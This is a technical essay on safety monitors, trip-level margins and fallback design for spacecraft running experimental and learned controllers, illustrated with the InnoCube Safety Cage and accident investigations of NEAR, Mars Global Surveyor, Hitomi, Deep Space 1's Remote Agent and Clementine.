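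## Monitors, trip levels and the time an abort takes

A temperature limit protects an instrument only if it leaves enough time for the shutdown. The software has to read the sensor, compare the reading with the limit and cut the power, and the temperature may keep rising while it does so. A monitor whose limit equals the damaging value will usually act too late, so the limit should be lower, by a margin that depends on how fast the monitored value can rise and how long the whole abort takes.

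### From a reading to a trip

Some monitors trip only after a set number of consecutive readings break the limit. JPL's engineers call the counter for these readings a persistence filter. According to Morgan, it can keep a brief disturbance from triggering a response, give hardware time to settle after switch-on, or let another monitor detect the fault first.

The filter avoids false trips with little added delay. Suppose noise pushes one reading in a thousand over the limit, and the monitor takes one reading a second. If a single reading over the limit is enough for a trip, a 15-minute trial has about a 60% chance of ending because of a false trip. If the monitor needs three such readings in a row, the chance falls to about one in a million, but the monitor also trips two seconds later when the danger is real.

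This calculation assumes that each false reading is independent of the last, but disturbances often last for several readings. One such disturbance probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. A magnetic sensor in each leg was supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines. As SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* recounts, later tests showed that the sensors could also give a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings.

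JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* names early engine shutdown as the probable cause of the lander's loss, although no descent data exist to confirm it. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts had identified this failure as possible. They were not concerned after the contractor described the software and its testing, but the software did not work as intended. A persistence filter needs to be tested with the disturbances the real hardware produces, including those that occur only once in a mission.

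Sensors also have a maximum reading, and they saturate when the true value exceeds it. The motion sensor on the European lander Schiaparelli saturated before the lander crashed on Mars in 2016. According to the space journalist Leonard David, the root causes identified by the inquiry included an "inadequate persistence time" for the flag that reported the saturation. If a gyroscope's maximum reading is below the trip level, the monitor will never trip, however fast the spacecraft spins.

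### How low the limit has to be

The highest safe trip level follows from the worst case. Call the damaging value L, the trip level T, and the fastest possible rise r. The sensor may read too low by an error e, so the true value can reach T + e before a reading breaks the limit. It then keeps rising during the detection delay t_d, which covers the wait for the next sample and any further readings that the persistence filter needs. It rises further during the response delay t_r, until the abort has taken effect. The peak is therefore T + e + r(t_d + t_r), and this must not exceed L:

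T ≤ L − e − r(t_d + t_r)

Suppose an instrument suffers damage at 60°C and can warm by half a degree per second. Its sensor is accurate to one degree, the monitor takes a reading every four seconds, and switching the instrument off takes two seconds. If one reading is enough for a trip, detection and switch-off together take at most six seconds, and the limit can be as high as 56°C. If the monitor needs three readings in a row, they can take up to 14 seconds, and the limit can be no higher than 52°C.

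The rate r has to be the fastest rise the hardware allows, not the fastest anyone expects, because the monitor is there for when the controller behaves badly. The rule also assumes that the rise ends once the abort takes effect, which is not true of every danger. Heat can keep spreading from a warm component after the power goes off, and engineers then have to subtract this further rise as well.

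Smoothing the sensor data reduces noise but adds to t_d. Engineers had to weigh this trade-off when they set rotation limits for Ares I, a rocket that NASA was developing to carry astronauts. In *Launch Vehicle Failure Dynamics and Abort Triggering Analysis*, Hanson, Hill and Beard report that unfiltered data worked better, because the faster response more than made up for the noise. They also found that a limit on a combination of pointing error and rotation rate could detect a slowly developing failure sooner than separate limits on each.

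The response delay on Ares I included confirming the problem, commanding the abort and waiting for the escape motor to build up thrust. Hanson and colleagues checked the whole sequence by simulating failures at random moments and comparing when the crew left with when the rocket would break up or reach another fatal limit. These simulations are a useful supplement to the rule, which assumes that the fastest rise and the longest delays always occur together.

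### False trips and missed trips

The rule gives only an upper bound on T. Normal operation sets the lower bound. If a healthy vehicle sometimes reaches a value N, and the sensor may read too high by e, T has to be above N + e to avoid false trips. Sometimes the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, so no trip level will work. The team then has to make the danger develop more slowly, shorten the abort, improve the sensor or make the controller less aggressive.

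Where T should lie between the two bounds depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false trip on a satellite usually loses one trial, which operators can repeat, so a low limit makes sense. On a crewed rocket, a false trip ends the mission. Lo, Johnson and Breckenridge write in *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection* that a rocket's abort triggers have to detect real threats to the crew but must not react when the rocket can still reach orbit. Even on a satellite, frequent false trips tempt operators to raise the limit too far.

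The upper limit of the normal values is hard to determine. The Ares I team simulated thousands of failure-free flights, varying the wind, the engine performance and other conditions. They first assumed that the results followed a bell curve and set the trip level for a false abort probability of about one in a million. When they repeated 2,000 simulated flights with new random numbers, they got false aborts. The extreme values were much higher than a bell curve predicts, sometimes more than twice the value that 95% of the flights stayed below.

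The team then fitted a curve to only the highest 5% of the results. Their curve gives a trip level of µ + σ ln(1/p), where µ is the value at which this tail begins, σ describes how slowly the tail thins out, and p is the accepted probability of a false abort. A false abort can occur at many points in a flight, so p has to be smaller than the target for the whole flight. For example, if values 2,000 feet apart are largely unrelated, a climb of 200,000 feet contains about 100 separate opportunities for a false abort. Setting p to a hundredth of the whole-flight target then raises the trip level by 4.6σ.

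At some altitudes the fitted curve was still below the highest simulated value, so the engineers added margins based on judgement and an allowance for wind gusts. Hanson and colleagues warn that errors in the simulation could make the levels wrong, and they recommend checking the simulation with test flights before anyone relies on the levels. This is harder for a team testing an experimental controller, because the trial may be the first flight that could show what is normal.

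Broken sensors can cause both false trips and missed dangers. Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, in *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, analyse a monitor that averages four pressure sensors and recommends an abort if the pressure stays too low. Suppose the limit is 32 units and the true pressure is a healthy 40. If one sensor fails and reads zero, the average drops to 30 and the monitor trips falsely. If the true pressure is a dangerous 20 and one sensor sticks at 100, the average is 40 and the monitor does not trip. Their design can include software that discards suspect readings before averaging. A sudden jump to zero or full scale is fairly easy to recognise, but a slow drift is not.

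### The Safety Cage on InnoCube

InnoCube's team took the Safety Cage from a machine-learning handbook by the European Cooperation for Space Standardization. The handbook (ECSS, 2024) defines a safety cage as a set of safety rules "designed to abort all paths to the catastrophic states". A warning zone lies between the safe states and the catastrophic ones, where there is still time to intervene. An intervention can block a change or force one, such as switching to another controller.

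The cage should be tight enough to stop harmful output but loose enough for the learned controller to work. ECSS makes reaction time a driving factor in the design. It also advises building the cage from conventional software or hardware, because another learned model could add new ways to fail: "Do not mitigate ML with more ML".

The handbook's method starts with a failure analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of the system could fail and trace the effects on the whole. On InnoCube the main danger was a fast spin. At their rated capacity, the reaction wheels can spin the satellite from rest to about 40 degrees per second around its X or Y axis, and to about 175 around Z, the long axis, where it has much less inertia. Djebko and colleagues considered rates above 20 degrees per second potentially critical. Such a spin could strain the flexible antenna rods, weaken the radio link and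 make the solar panels less effective.

The analysis found several ways the satellite could end up spinning. A faulty controller could drive the wheels too hard, or wrong commands to the magnetic coils could slowly spin the satellite up. A loss of power to the wheels could also spin it up. The wheels gradually store momentum as they hold the satellite steady against outside disturbances, and they pass that momentum to the satellite when they run down.

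The Safety Cage combined hard limits with a monitor. During the main tests in December 2025, it limited wheel speeds to 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) on X and Y and 700 rpm on Z, and changes in wheel speed to 100 rpm per second. The software clipped any larger command to these values. The monitor's rotation rate limit was 20 degrees per second on each axis.

The monitor switches off the active controller as soon as a reading exceeds the limit, so it apparently uses no persistence filter for rotation. The satellite then goes idle, and after a set period it turns the wheels off to save power. It stays idle until operators reset and reconfigure it, so a faulty controller cannot regain control by itself.

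The cage also limited each experiment to 15 minutes, for safety and to save power. In the first tests, operators had sent commands live during ground contacts of up to about 12 minutes. The time limit came in when the satellite could run experiments unsupervised from a command list. The limit requires no sensor and restricts how long momentum can build up unnoticed.

### What the limits guarantee

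Djebko and colleagues explain that the caps on wheel torque and speed limit how fast the satellite can spin, but give no figures. The published inertias are enough to calculate the limits. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite gains equal angular momentum in the opposite direction, so its rotation rate is the wheel's speed times the ratio of the wheel's inertia to the satellite's. The results in the table treat each axis separately and assume that the satellite and its wheels start from rest.

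| Axis | Satellite's inertia (kg·m²) | Gain in rate each second, full torque | Gain in rate each second, 100 rpm/s cap | Highest rate at the wheel-speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0428 | 2.7°/s | 0.8°/s | 11.9°/s |
| Y | 0.0422 | 2.7°/s | 0.8°/s | 12.1°/s |
| Z | 0.00985 | 11.6°/s | 3.5°/s | 24.2°/s |

The wheel-speed caps alone keep the satellite well below 20 degrees per second on X and Y, but not on Z, where the monitor is still necessary. On the first flight in October, the cap on Z was 500 rpm, which would have limited the rate from rest to about 17 degrees per second. Raising the cap to 700 rpm gave the controller more room but removed that guarantee.

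The higher cap may also have prevented false trips. The measured speed of the Z wheel once jumped by about 185 rpm although the satellite's motion did not change. The wheels were unreliable below about 350 rpm, and a jump of that size from 350 rpm would give a reading of 535 rpm. If the monitor used the cap as its limit, this reading would have ended a trial under the old cap but not under the new one.

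The guarantee on X and Y also depends on the starting conditions. If a wheel is already turning at 1,500 rpm in one direction while the satellite is still, a faulty controller can reverse it to 1,500 rpm in the other. This doubles the change in wheel speed, so the satellite can reach 24 degrees per second on these axes too. A satellite already rotating when the experiment starts also has less margin. InnoCube began one manoeuvre on 13 December at about 6 degrees per second around Z.

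The torque cap matters because it lowers r in the trip-level rule. The attitude software runs once a second, so up to a second can pass before the monitor reads an excessive rate. If stopping the wheels' acceleration takes one more second, the rate around Z can rise by about 7 degrees per second over the two seconds at the capped torque. Ground tests of the gyroscopes suggest an error of about 0.3 degrees per second. The satellite could reach about 27 degrees per second before the abort took effect if it was already rotating when the experiment started. At full torque, it could reach almost 44 degrees per second.

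Djebko and colleagues do not give a rate at which the antenna rods would break. A trip level of 20 degrees per second satisfies the rule if damage begins at 27 or more, but if damage began at 20, the level would have to be just under 13. The description of the hazard suggests gradual strain rather than sudden breakage at 20, so the chosen level was probably reasonable. A persistence filter of three readings would have made that level much harder to justify, because two more seconds at the capped torque add another 7 degrees per second.

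Going idle stops the satellite's acceleration but not its spin, because the wheels keep turning at the speed they have reached. If the controller spun the satellite up from rest, the wheels hold equal momentum in the opposite direction, so the satellite slows down with them when they lose power. If the wheels stored momentum from outside disturbances, the satellite speeds up when they lose power. A wheel at its speed cap could take a still satellite to about 12 degrees per second on X or Y and 24 on Z. The monitor cannot prevent this because its response includes cutting power to the wheels, so only the speed cap and the time limit restrict this spin-up.

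### Retraining the controller to fit the cage

The team tightened the safety limits after uploading the first version of LeLaR but before the first test. That version coped with the clipped wheel commands, although its training had not included them. The team retrained LeLaR because the first version might have exceeded the rotation limit on a long turn.

The new training included the cage's limits in the simulation and penalised fast rotation. InnoCube's operators recommended 10 degrees per second as a soft maximum, half the trip level. For each axis rotating faster than that, the reward function subtracted five times the square of the excess. The penalty was therefore 20 points at 12 degrees per second and 500 at 20, while a step that brought the satellite closer to a distant target earned at most one point. At the capped torque, a spin around Z takes about three seconds to rise from 10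 degrees per second to 20.

The team also penalised large changes from one wheel command to the next. Without this penalty, the network might have kept its score high by switching the wheels rapidly between extremes. ECSS recommends including a cage's rules in training because doing so makes forbidden outputs less likely and can improve the controller's performance.

Penalising a controller in training for exceeding a limit does not replace enforcing that limit in flight. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) notes that safety claims for learned controllers depend on whether the limits are penalised in training, optimised on average or enforced by a filter during operation. The training penalty made LeLaR less likely to spin the satellite too fast in situations that resembled the simulation, but the Safety Cage applied the same limit however the network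 behaved.

No experiment triggered the Safety Cage. On 17 December 2025 the retrained network made six turns of 120 degrees, and each took between 44 and 96 seconds to settle within one degree of the target. The fastest turn averaged less than 3 degrees per second. Peak rates were higher, but the turns did not require anything near 20 degrees per second. The monitor probably had no dangerous spin to stop, so the lack of a trigger is weak evidence that it would have stopped one in time.

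## What takes over after an abort, and when aborting does harm

An abort protects a vehicle only if the vehicle can still reach a safe state. The Safety Cage can respond to a dangerous spin by doing almost nothing, because InnoCube collects enough power even while it tumbles. Few vehicles can do this at every stage of a mission. A lander that shuts off its engines during descent will fall, and a probe that stops a burn halfway ends up on an unplanned path.

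### What each fallback needs

Idling is the most dependable fallback where it works, because no program has to do anything correctly. It works only if the danger does not grow while nothing controls the vehicle. Engineers can sometimes choose a path that makes idling safe. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes elliptical paths on which one satellite can circle another without using fuel. If its thrusters fail, it keeps circling and does not hit the other satellite. But a docking craft has to fly towards its target, so idling on the final approach could cause a collision.

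Safe mode needs far more to go right, because the spacecraft has to find the Sun, turn its solar panels towards it and hold them there before the battery runs out. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes the sequence for Hitomi, the Japanese space agency's X-ray satellite. Hitomi would switch to its backup sensors, computer and thrusters, and stop any rotation faster than 0.08 degrees per second. It would then look for the Sun, rotating about one axis after another if necessary, point its panels at the Sun and rotate slowly to save propellant. Even if every step succeeds, safe mode secures only power, temperature and communication, so it does not help a craft that is about to hit something.

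A conventional controller can take over the experiment's task as well as keep the vehicle safe. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues call this a reversionary guardrail, while a recovery guardrail only prevents a particular harm, such as a collision. An aircraft needs a reversionary fallback, which is often a pilot. On a satellite, a reversionary fallback allows work to continue after an abort. However, it normally uses the same sensors and actuators as the experiment. If a faulty wheel caused the problem, the conventional controller would have to use that wheel too, which is a reason to idle instead if the vehicle can.

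Near another spacecraft, the fallback may have to be a prepared escape manoeuvre, such as braking hard or backing away, to avoid a collision. In 2005, NASA's DART craft collided with the satellite it was approaching. An escape manoeuvre is short, so engineers can simulate it from many starting points before the flight. But it uses fuel even if a false alarm triggered it, and when it ends the craft still needs another fallback, usually safe mode.

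These demands help explain why early experiments in spacecraft control have focused on pointing. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues note that pointing errors can reduce power or interrupt communication, but consider these risks manageable compared with those of letting a program change the satellite's path.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The classic design for handing over control in time is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. An untrusted controller normally runs the vehicle, a simpler trusted controller serves as a backup, and a switch chooses between their commands. Safety depends on the trusted controller and the switch, so the untrusted controller can be as complicated as its developers like.

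Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues define the switch using a safe set, which contains every state that satisfies all the safety limits. The switch predicts where the untrusted controller's command will take the vehicle. If the vehicle would stay in the safe set, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, it sends the trusted controller's command.

Switching to the trusted controller works only if that controller can keep the vehicle safe from the point where it takes over. Even if a vehicle is within all its limits, it may be too late for the controller to keep it there. The switch therefore has to happen before the vehicle leaves the recoverable set. This is the smaller set of states from which the trusted controller can take over, after any switching delay, and keep the vehicle within all its limits from then on.

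Suppose a craft approaches a keep-out plane, a boundary it must not cross, at v = 0.1 m/s. Its thrusters can slow it by a = 0.001 m/s², and the switch takes t = 5 s. If the craft coasts during the delay, the distance it needs is

D = vt + v²/(2a) = 0.5 m + 5 m = 5.5 m

But a faulty controller may spend those five seconds accelerating towards the plane. If it does so at the same 0.001 m/s², the craft travels slightly further during the delay and is moving at 0.105 m/s when braking begins:

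D = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2a) ≈ 0.51 m + 5.51 m ≈ 6.0 m

The switch therefore has to act while the craft is at least 6.0 metres away, and most of that distance is for braking. The trip-level rule for a temperature or a rotation rate works if the danger stops growing once the abort takes effect. Here the trusted controller takes over after five seconds, but the craft keeps approaching for another 105 seconds.

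A craft three metres from the plane and approaching at 0.1 m/s has not broken any limit, but even if it brakes immediately, it will cross the plane at about 0.06 m/s. A monitor that trips at a fixed distance of three metres would therefore act too late at this speed, though it would be adequate at 0.05 m/s. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 0.2 m/s the craft needs about 22 metres to stop. The switch has to take both distance and speed into account.

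The recoverable set also depends on the condition of the fallback. If a thruster fails and the craft can brake only half as hard, the 6.0 metres increases to about 11.5 metres. A switch that still uses the old figure will hand over control too late, even though both the switch and the trusted controller are working as designed.

An explicit monitor stores the recoverable set as a formula, like the one above, which engineers work out before the flight. For more complicated motion, they may prefer an implicit monitor, which repeatedly simulates on board what would happen if the fallback took over, and trips when the predicted path breaks a limit. This needs no formula but takes more computing power. Both kinds of monitor depend on an accurate estimate of how well the fallback will perform.

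### Changing a command instead of replacing the controller

A switch takes all control away from the untrusted controller, whereas a filter leaves it in control and changes each command only as much as safety requires. If the controller outputs a command u_des, the filter sends the permitted command u that minimizes ‖u_des − u‖².

The filter uses a control barrier function to determine what to permit. This function, h, is positive while the vehicle has margin and falls to zero at the edge of the set the vehicle must stay in. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly the filter lets it shrink.

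For the craft and the keep-out plane, h can be the distance that would be left over if the craft braked at once: h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the plane. Suppose the filter lets h shrink by at most 5% of its current value per second. The acceleration towards the plane, w, then has to satisfy

w ≤ a(0.05h/v − 1)

At 0.1 m/s and nine metres from the plane, the controller may still accelerate at the full 0.001 m/s². At eight metres it may accelerate at half that rate, at seven it may only coast, and at six it has to brake at half strength. At five metres the filter requires full braking. This version assumes that the thrusters respond immediately, and any delay would require extra distance.

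The main advantage of a filter in a trial is that the controller can keep flying near the limit, where a switch would have ended the test. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues argue that this makes better use of scarce flight time. A filter can also enforce many limits together, while a switch usually handles one or a few and tends to act earlier than necessary. In a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues developed a way to enforce 14 limits at once. They used a filter where they could and a switch for limits that did not fit the filter's mathematics, such as total fuel use.

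However, if the autonomous program only chooses target directions and another program turns them into wheel commands, a filter on the target directions cannot directly limit the torque.

Another drawback of a filter is that it leaves a bad controller in charge. If a network produces nonsense, the filter may prevent a collision while the craft wastes its fuel or wanders about. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues also found that learned controllers trained with a filter came to rely on it in risky situations, unless the training penalised them each time it intervened. A trial with frequent interventions is therefore weak evidence of the controller's own ability. It would be sensible to let the filter correct occasional unsafe commands and to switch to the fallback if it intervenes too often.

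Published evidence for filters on satellites comes mainly from simulation. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues flew a learned pointing controller on a small satellite but left analysis of its guardrails to later work.

### A false trip and a missing command on NEAR

Three official investigations each describe a spacecraft on which protective software caused or worsened the damage. None was running an autonomy experiment, but an experiment's safety net often hands control to the same kind of software and so can fail in the same ways.

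On 20 December 1998, NASA's NEAR (Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous) probe began a 15-minute burn to match its speed to that of the asteroid Eros, but the engine stopped within a fraction of a second. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) gives the review board's findings.

The software was supposed to stop a burn if the engine pushed the probe sideways. It averaged four acceleration readings over four hundredths of a second and compared the result with a limit of 0.10 m/s². The jolt of a normal engine start probably exceeded 0.15 m/s², so the abort was a false alarm. The engine had produced a similar jolt in July 1997, the only other time it had fired in flight, but the team had not recognised its significance. The board concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during ignition, or at least filtered their readings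 more heavily or used a higher limit.

Stopping the engine did no damage itself. A 34-second script of stored commands then put NEAR into safe mode, which required a 19-degree turn. The script should have switched the attitude software back to the reaction wheels, but that command was missing. So the software began the turn with the large thrusters it had used during the burn, and the probe reached a turn rate of about one degree per second. The script then cut power to the thrusters. The wheels took over but could not stop the turn in time, and NEAR rotated past the Sun's direction.

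After a warm-up period, the software used the thrusters to remove the excess momentum. The thrusters stayed on for a few seconds afterwards. The attitude software was still set to steer with them, so it fired them to turn back towards the Sun, which added momentum again. The second attempt to remove it took longer than 300 seconds, so another rule switched to the backup attitude computer, which steered with the wheels by default.

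In the board's simulations, the probe then recovered quickly unless the investigators added another fault. In flight, it tried 15 times to remove momentum, fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kg of fuel. Controllers had no contact with it for 27 hours. Low voltage had switched off the data recorder and erased its contents, and after more than 128 simulations the board still could not explain the later attempts. The board credited fault protection with keeping the battery from running down completely, but thought the same software might have prolonged the recovery.

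NEAR flew past Eros. The faulty fallback delayed its rendezvous by 13 months and used up the mission's fuel reserve. The board thought that without the script error, the team could probably have recovered the probe in time for one of the backup burns and put it into orbit in January 1999, as planned. The false trip alone would then have caused only a short delay.

The team had relied on an abort script it had not tested. Before the burn, operators ran the commands on a simulator with copies of the flight processors, but they did not simulate an abort. When the investigators did, every run showed the script's harmful effect. The simulator was difficult to use and often gave strange results, which discouraged thorough testing. The script for the 1997 burn had included the missing command, and the board could not determine when or why it had disappeared.

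### The wrong attitude on Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after ten years of operation. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by a NASA review board, traces the probable cause to a mistake in June 2006. Operators had found a tiny difference between two stored copies of an antenna direction. While correcting it, they wrote data to the wrong memory addresses. This removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the direction in which the main antenna would point in contingency mode, the spacecraft's emergency state.

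On 2 November a command to turn the panels away from the Sun drove one of them against its mechanical stop. Fault protection diagnosed a stuck joint and put the spacecraft into contingency mode. The resulting attitude exposed one of the two batteries to direct sunlight, and it overheated. The power software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery too early on every orbit. The other battery could not supply the whole spacecraft, and the board estimated that both were empty within 12 hours. According to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the spacecraft had probably lost control of its orientation within 11 hours.

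Ground controllers had little chance to intervene. During a 13-minute contact they saw many alarms, but the telemetry showed no immediate danger, and the panel was moving freely on its backup controller. At the next scheduled contact, about two hours later, their main receivers detected no signal. The spacecraft was in the correct attitude to communicate, but the corrupted value made the antenna point away from Earth.

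The panel was moving again, so its fault was a much smaller problem than the spacecraft's response. Fault protection relied on the contingency attitude being safe for the whole spacecraft, but it was unsafe for one battery. The power software made the error worse because it was designed to allow for only one cause of a hot battery. Contingency mode also brought the wrong antenna direction into use, five months after the mistake that caused it.

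### Wrong thruster settings on Hitomi

Hitomi broke up on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. It had just finished a turn when its star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's attitude from the stars, briefly stopped supplying data. This left a large error in the software's correction for the gyroscopes. The software calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees per hour when it was actually still. The reaction wheels tried to cancel this rotation, which set the satellite turning at about that rate.

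The star tracker soon recovered and measured the true attitude. By then its readings differed from the calculated attitude by more than one degree, and the software treated any difference that large as a star tracker fault and rejected the readings. Hitomi also had a Sun sensor that could have revealed the error, but the software did not use it to determine attitude.

Over the next six hours the wheels kept accumulating momentum, because the magnetic coils that should have removed it were being controlled using the wrong attitude. At the last contact, which ended at 10:04 Japanese time, the stored momentum was 112 newton metre seconds, close to the limit of 120. JAXA had no later telemetry and worked out the remaining events from simulations and ground observations.

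A few minutes after the contact, the momentum probably passed the limit, and the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The thrusters should have stopped the rotation and turned the solar panels to the Sun, but their control parameters were wrong, and they made the satellite spin faster. About half an hour later, the panels and the boom carrying some of the instruments broke off.

Hitomi had been turning at only 0.006 degrees per second before the trip. JAXA calculated that the boom would break at roughly 90 to 125 degrees per second, depending on the axis, and the panels at about 150. The trip itself was still justified, because the wheels were close to their limit and the panels were facing away from the Sun. Leaving the satellite as it was would also have been dangerous, though the danger would have developed more slowly.

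Safe mode could protect Hitomi only if the stored parameters suited its thrusters and its current shape. *Japan Abandons All Hope of Saving Ailing Hitomi Astronomy Satellite*, a Space.com article published before JAXA's final report, says investigators believed that controllers had updated a parameter after the boom extended, possibly incorrectly. With correct settings, the satellite could almost certainly have recovered from such a slow rotation. Neither the backup thrusters and computer nor triggering safe mode earlier could have made up for wrong ones.

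### Testing the fallback

A low trip level makes sense on a satellite if a false trip loses only one trial, which is true only if the fallback works. If a real danger arises in one trial in 1,000 and a false trip in one trial in 20, and the monitor catches every danger, the net starts the fallback 51 times in 1,000 trials to prevent one accident. If a failed fallback always damages the vehicle, and the fallback fails more than about 2% of the time, the vehicle would be safer without the net.

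More generally, if p is the chance of a real danger in a trial, f the chance of a false trip and q the chance that the fallback fails, the net reduces accidents only if

q < p/(p + f)

A better fallback lowers q, and fewer false trips raise the limit q must stay below. A team that cannot show its fallback is very reliable should therefore be wary of setting trip levels too low.

Ground tests could have exposed the errors on NEAR and Hitomi. When JAXA simulated Hitomi's safe mode with the wrong thruster parameters, it reproduced the accelerating spin, and every simulated abort on NEAR showed the effect of the missing command. In both cases the test had to use the actual commands or parameters on board. NEAR's team had tested burn aborts before launch, but with earlier versions of the attitude software. Hoffman and colleagues recommended repeating such tests whenever the software or its protective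 rules change, and reviewing parameters as carefully as program code. They also wanted simpler safe modes, because NEAR's involved frequent handovers between several computers.

Mars Global Surveyor needed a different check. Its operators had found the original difference between the two antenna values by reading out the spacecraft's memory, and another full readout after the correction could have revealed the misplaced data before contingency mode used it. The review board said the mission should have periodically checked whether its control parameters still suited the spacecraft.

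Operators can also trigger the fallback before a trial, while they have contact with the vehicle. This can reveal problems that the testbed does not reproduce, but the fallback then runs on the real vehicle. On Hitomi, such a rehearsal would have started the same spin, and controllers would have had to turn off the thrusters before the panels broke.

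## Failures that leave every monitored value normal

A fallback helps only if something starts it. On 18 May 1999 the Remote Agent failed to turn off Deep Space 1's ion engine, and no onboard monitor reacted. The engine was running normally, the spacecraft was in good condition, and the experiment's telemetry looked healthy apart from a stalled plan. People stopped the trial because they knew the engine should have been off by then.

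### The first run

The team had planned to start the trial with a 12-hour confidence-building run, without onboard planning or engine thrust. It had three weeks for the trial, starting on 10 May, but on 6 May an anomaly put the probe into safe mode. Recovery took about a week, and the project needed the third week to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. With one week left, the team skipped the 12-hour run and started with a two-day run.

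Telemetry confirmed the start at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The team first became worried soon afterward, when a ground display showed the planner backtracking (undoing earlier choices and trying others) far more than in a testbed run the day before. It still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the probe's file of target asteroids differed from the testbed's, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

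The program then dealt with a simulated fault in the camera's power switch, turned the probe to photograph asteroids and started the engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, it became clear that the program had not sent the command to stop thrusting. Bernard and colleagues had set up the program to send a telemetry packet for every significant event, including messages between its own parts. These packets showed that the program was still running and had not abandoned its plan, but had stopped carrying it out, so the trouble went beyond a single missing command.

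Controllers used low-level commands to get more information from the program, then shut it off through the manager. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives the run's length as 29 hours, which would mean it stopped at about 4 p.m., some nine hours after the problem was discovered. The controllers could take their time because an ion engine pushes very gently and uses little propellant.

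### How two threads blocked each other

By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found a race condition, an error that appears only when parts of a program run in a particular order. The software that carried out plans ran several threads, separate sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. Two of them coordinated by signalling events to each other, and a counter recorded how often each event had occurred.

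Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, show the faulty code. One thread, here called A, waited for event 1 and then signalled event 2. Its partner, B, waited for event 2 and signalled event 1. Before going to sleep, A compared the counter for event 1 with the value it had last stored. A higher count meant that an event had arrived while A was busy, so A carried on without sleeping. The deadlock needed the following order:

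1. A has stored a count of 7 and finds the counter still at 7, so it is about to go to sleep.
2. The processor switches to B before A is asleep.
3. B signals event 1, and the counter rises to 8. The signal wakes only threads that are already asleep, so it has no effect on A.
4. B goes to sleep until event 2 arrives.
5. The processor switches back to A, which does not repeat the comparison and goes to sleep until the next event 1.

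Each thread was now waiting for an event that only the other could send. Placing A's comparison and the start of its sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt, would prevent this. B's signal would then arrive either before the comparison, and A would see the higher count, or after A had fallen asleep, and the signal would wake it.

The team quickly wrote a patch, but the project chose not to upload it because there had been too little time to test it and the deadlock had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground.

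In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had found the same mistake in a monitor in another part of the program. The monitor slept until relevant data changed, then checked whether the conditions that running tasks relied on still held. If a condition failed after the monitor's last check for changes but before it went to sleep, the monitor missed the failure. A check inside the experiment could therefore fail as silently as the tasks it was checking.

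### Why no monitor tripped

A command check cannot react to a command that never arrives. Limits on measured values did not help either, because a running ion engine produces normal readings. The deadlocked threads were asleep and used almost no processor time, so they could not exceed the experiment's share of it.

The Remote Agent's components also sent heartbeats, short messages meant to show that they were still running. A heartbeat shows only that the code sending it is running. If that code is separate from the thread doing the work, the heartbeat can continue for as long as the thread is stuck.

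A program can also stay active and achieve nothing useful. In February 2005, EO-1's planner kept deleting observations, which defeated the purpose of the mission. There was no reason for a safety monitor to intervene, because dropping an observation is a permitted change to the schedule and taking no pictures does not endanger the satellite.

### The second run

Overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. It also prepared a procedure for meeting most of them if the deadlock came back. The run began on the morning of Friday 21 May, and the program handled three simulated faults correctly. It reset an electronics unit, diagnosed a failure in a sensor rather than in the device it measured, and switched to other thrusters when one appeared to be stuck off.

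A real fault occurred while the Remote Agent was starting the ion engine. A message from the flight software about the engine's state never arrived. The Remote Agent's diagnosis module inferred the state of each device by looking for a combination of states that fitted both the commands sent and the readings received. Without the message, it inferred the wrong state for the engine. The Remote Agent stopped sending startup commands, which Nayak and colleagues consider correct because the engine had apparently not completed a step. But it then continued the run with an incorrect estimate of the engine's state.

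The error did no harm, which Bernard and colleagues attribute to luck. A different error about the same engine could have been worse. If the program had treated a running engine as off, it would not have sent a stop command, and the engine would have stayed on without any deadlock.

Monitors that measure the vehicle cannot detect incorrect information in the software until the software acts on it. Hitomi's false rotation estimate affected the satellite only when the wheels responded to it. The Remote Agent's error stayed in its memory, so every measurement of the spacecraft could be correct while the program's record of the spacecraft's state was wrong.

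### Clementine's frozen computer

In 1994, a program on the US Defense Department's Clementine probe stopped after turning on a thruster. Clementine had tested lightweight sensors and mapped the Moon, and was on its way to the asteroid Geographos. NASA records that on 7 May a computer problem made a thruster fire until all the propellant was gone, leaving the probe tumbling out of control. The flyby was cancelled, and with it a test of autonomous navigation, according to the National Academies.

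The Aerospace Corporation, which investigates anomalies on US national security space missions, explained the failure in a 2007 article. Clementine's computer froze immediately after commanding a thruster to fire. Its watchdog, a software routine meant to stop a thruster that fired for too long, could not run on the frozen computer. Engineers had prepared software patches but had not uploaded them.

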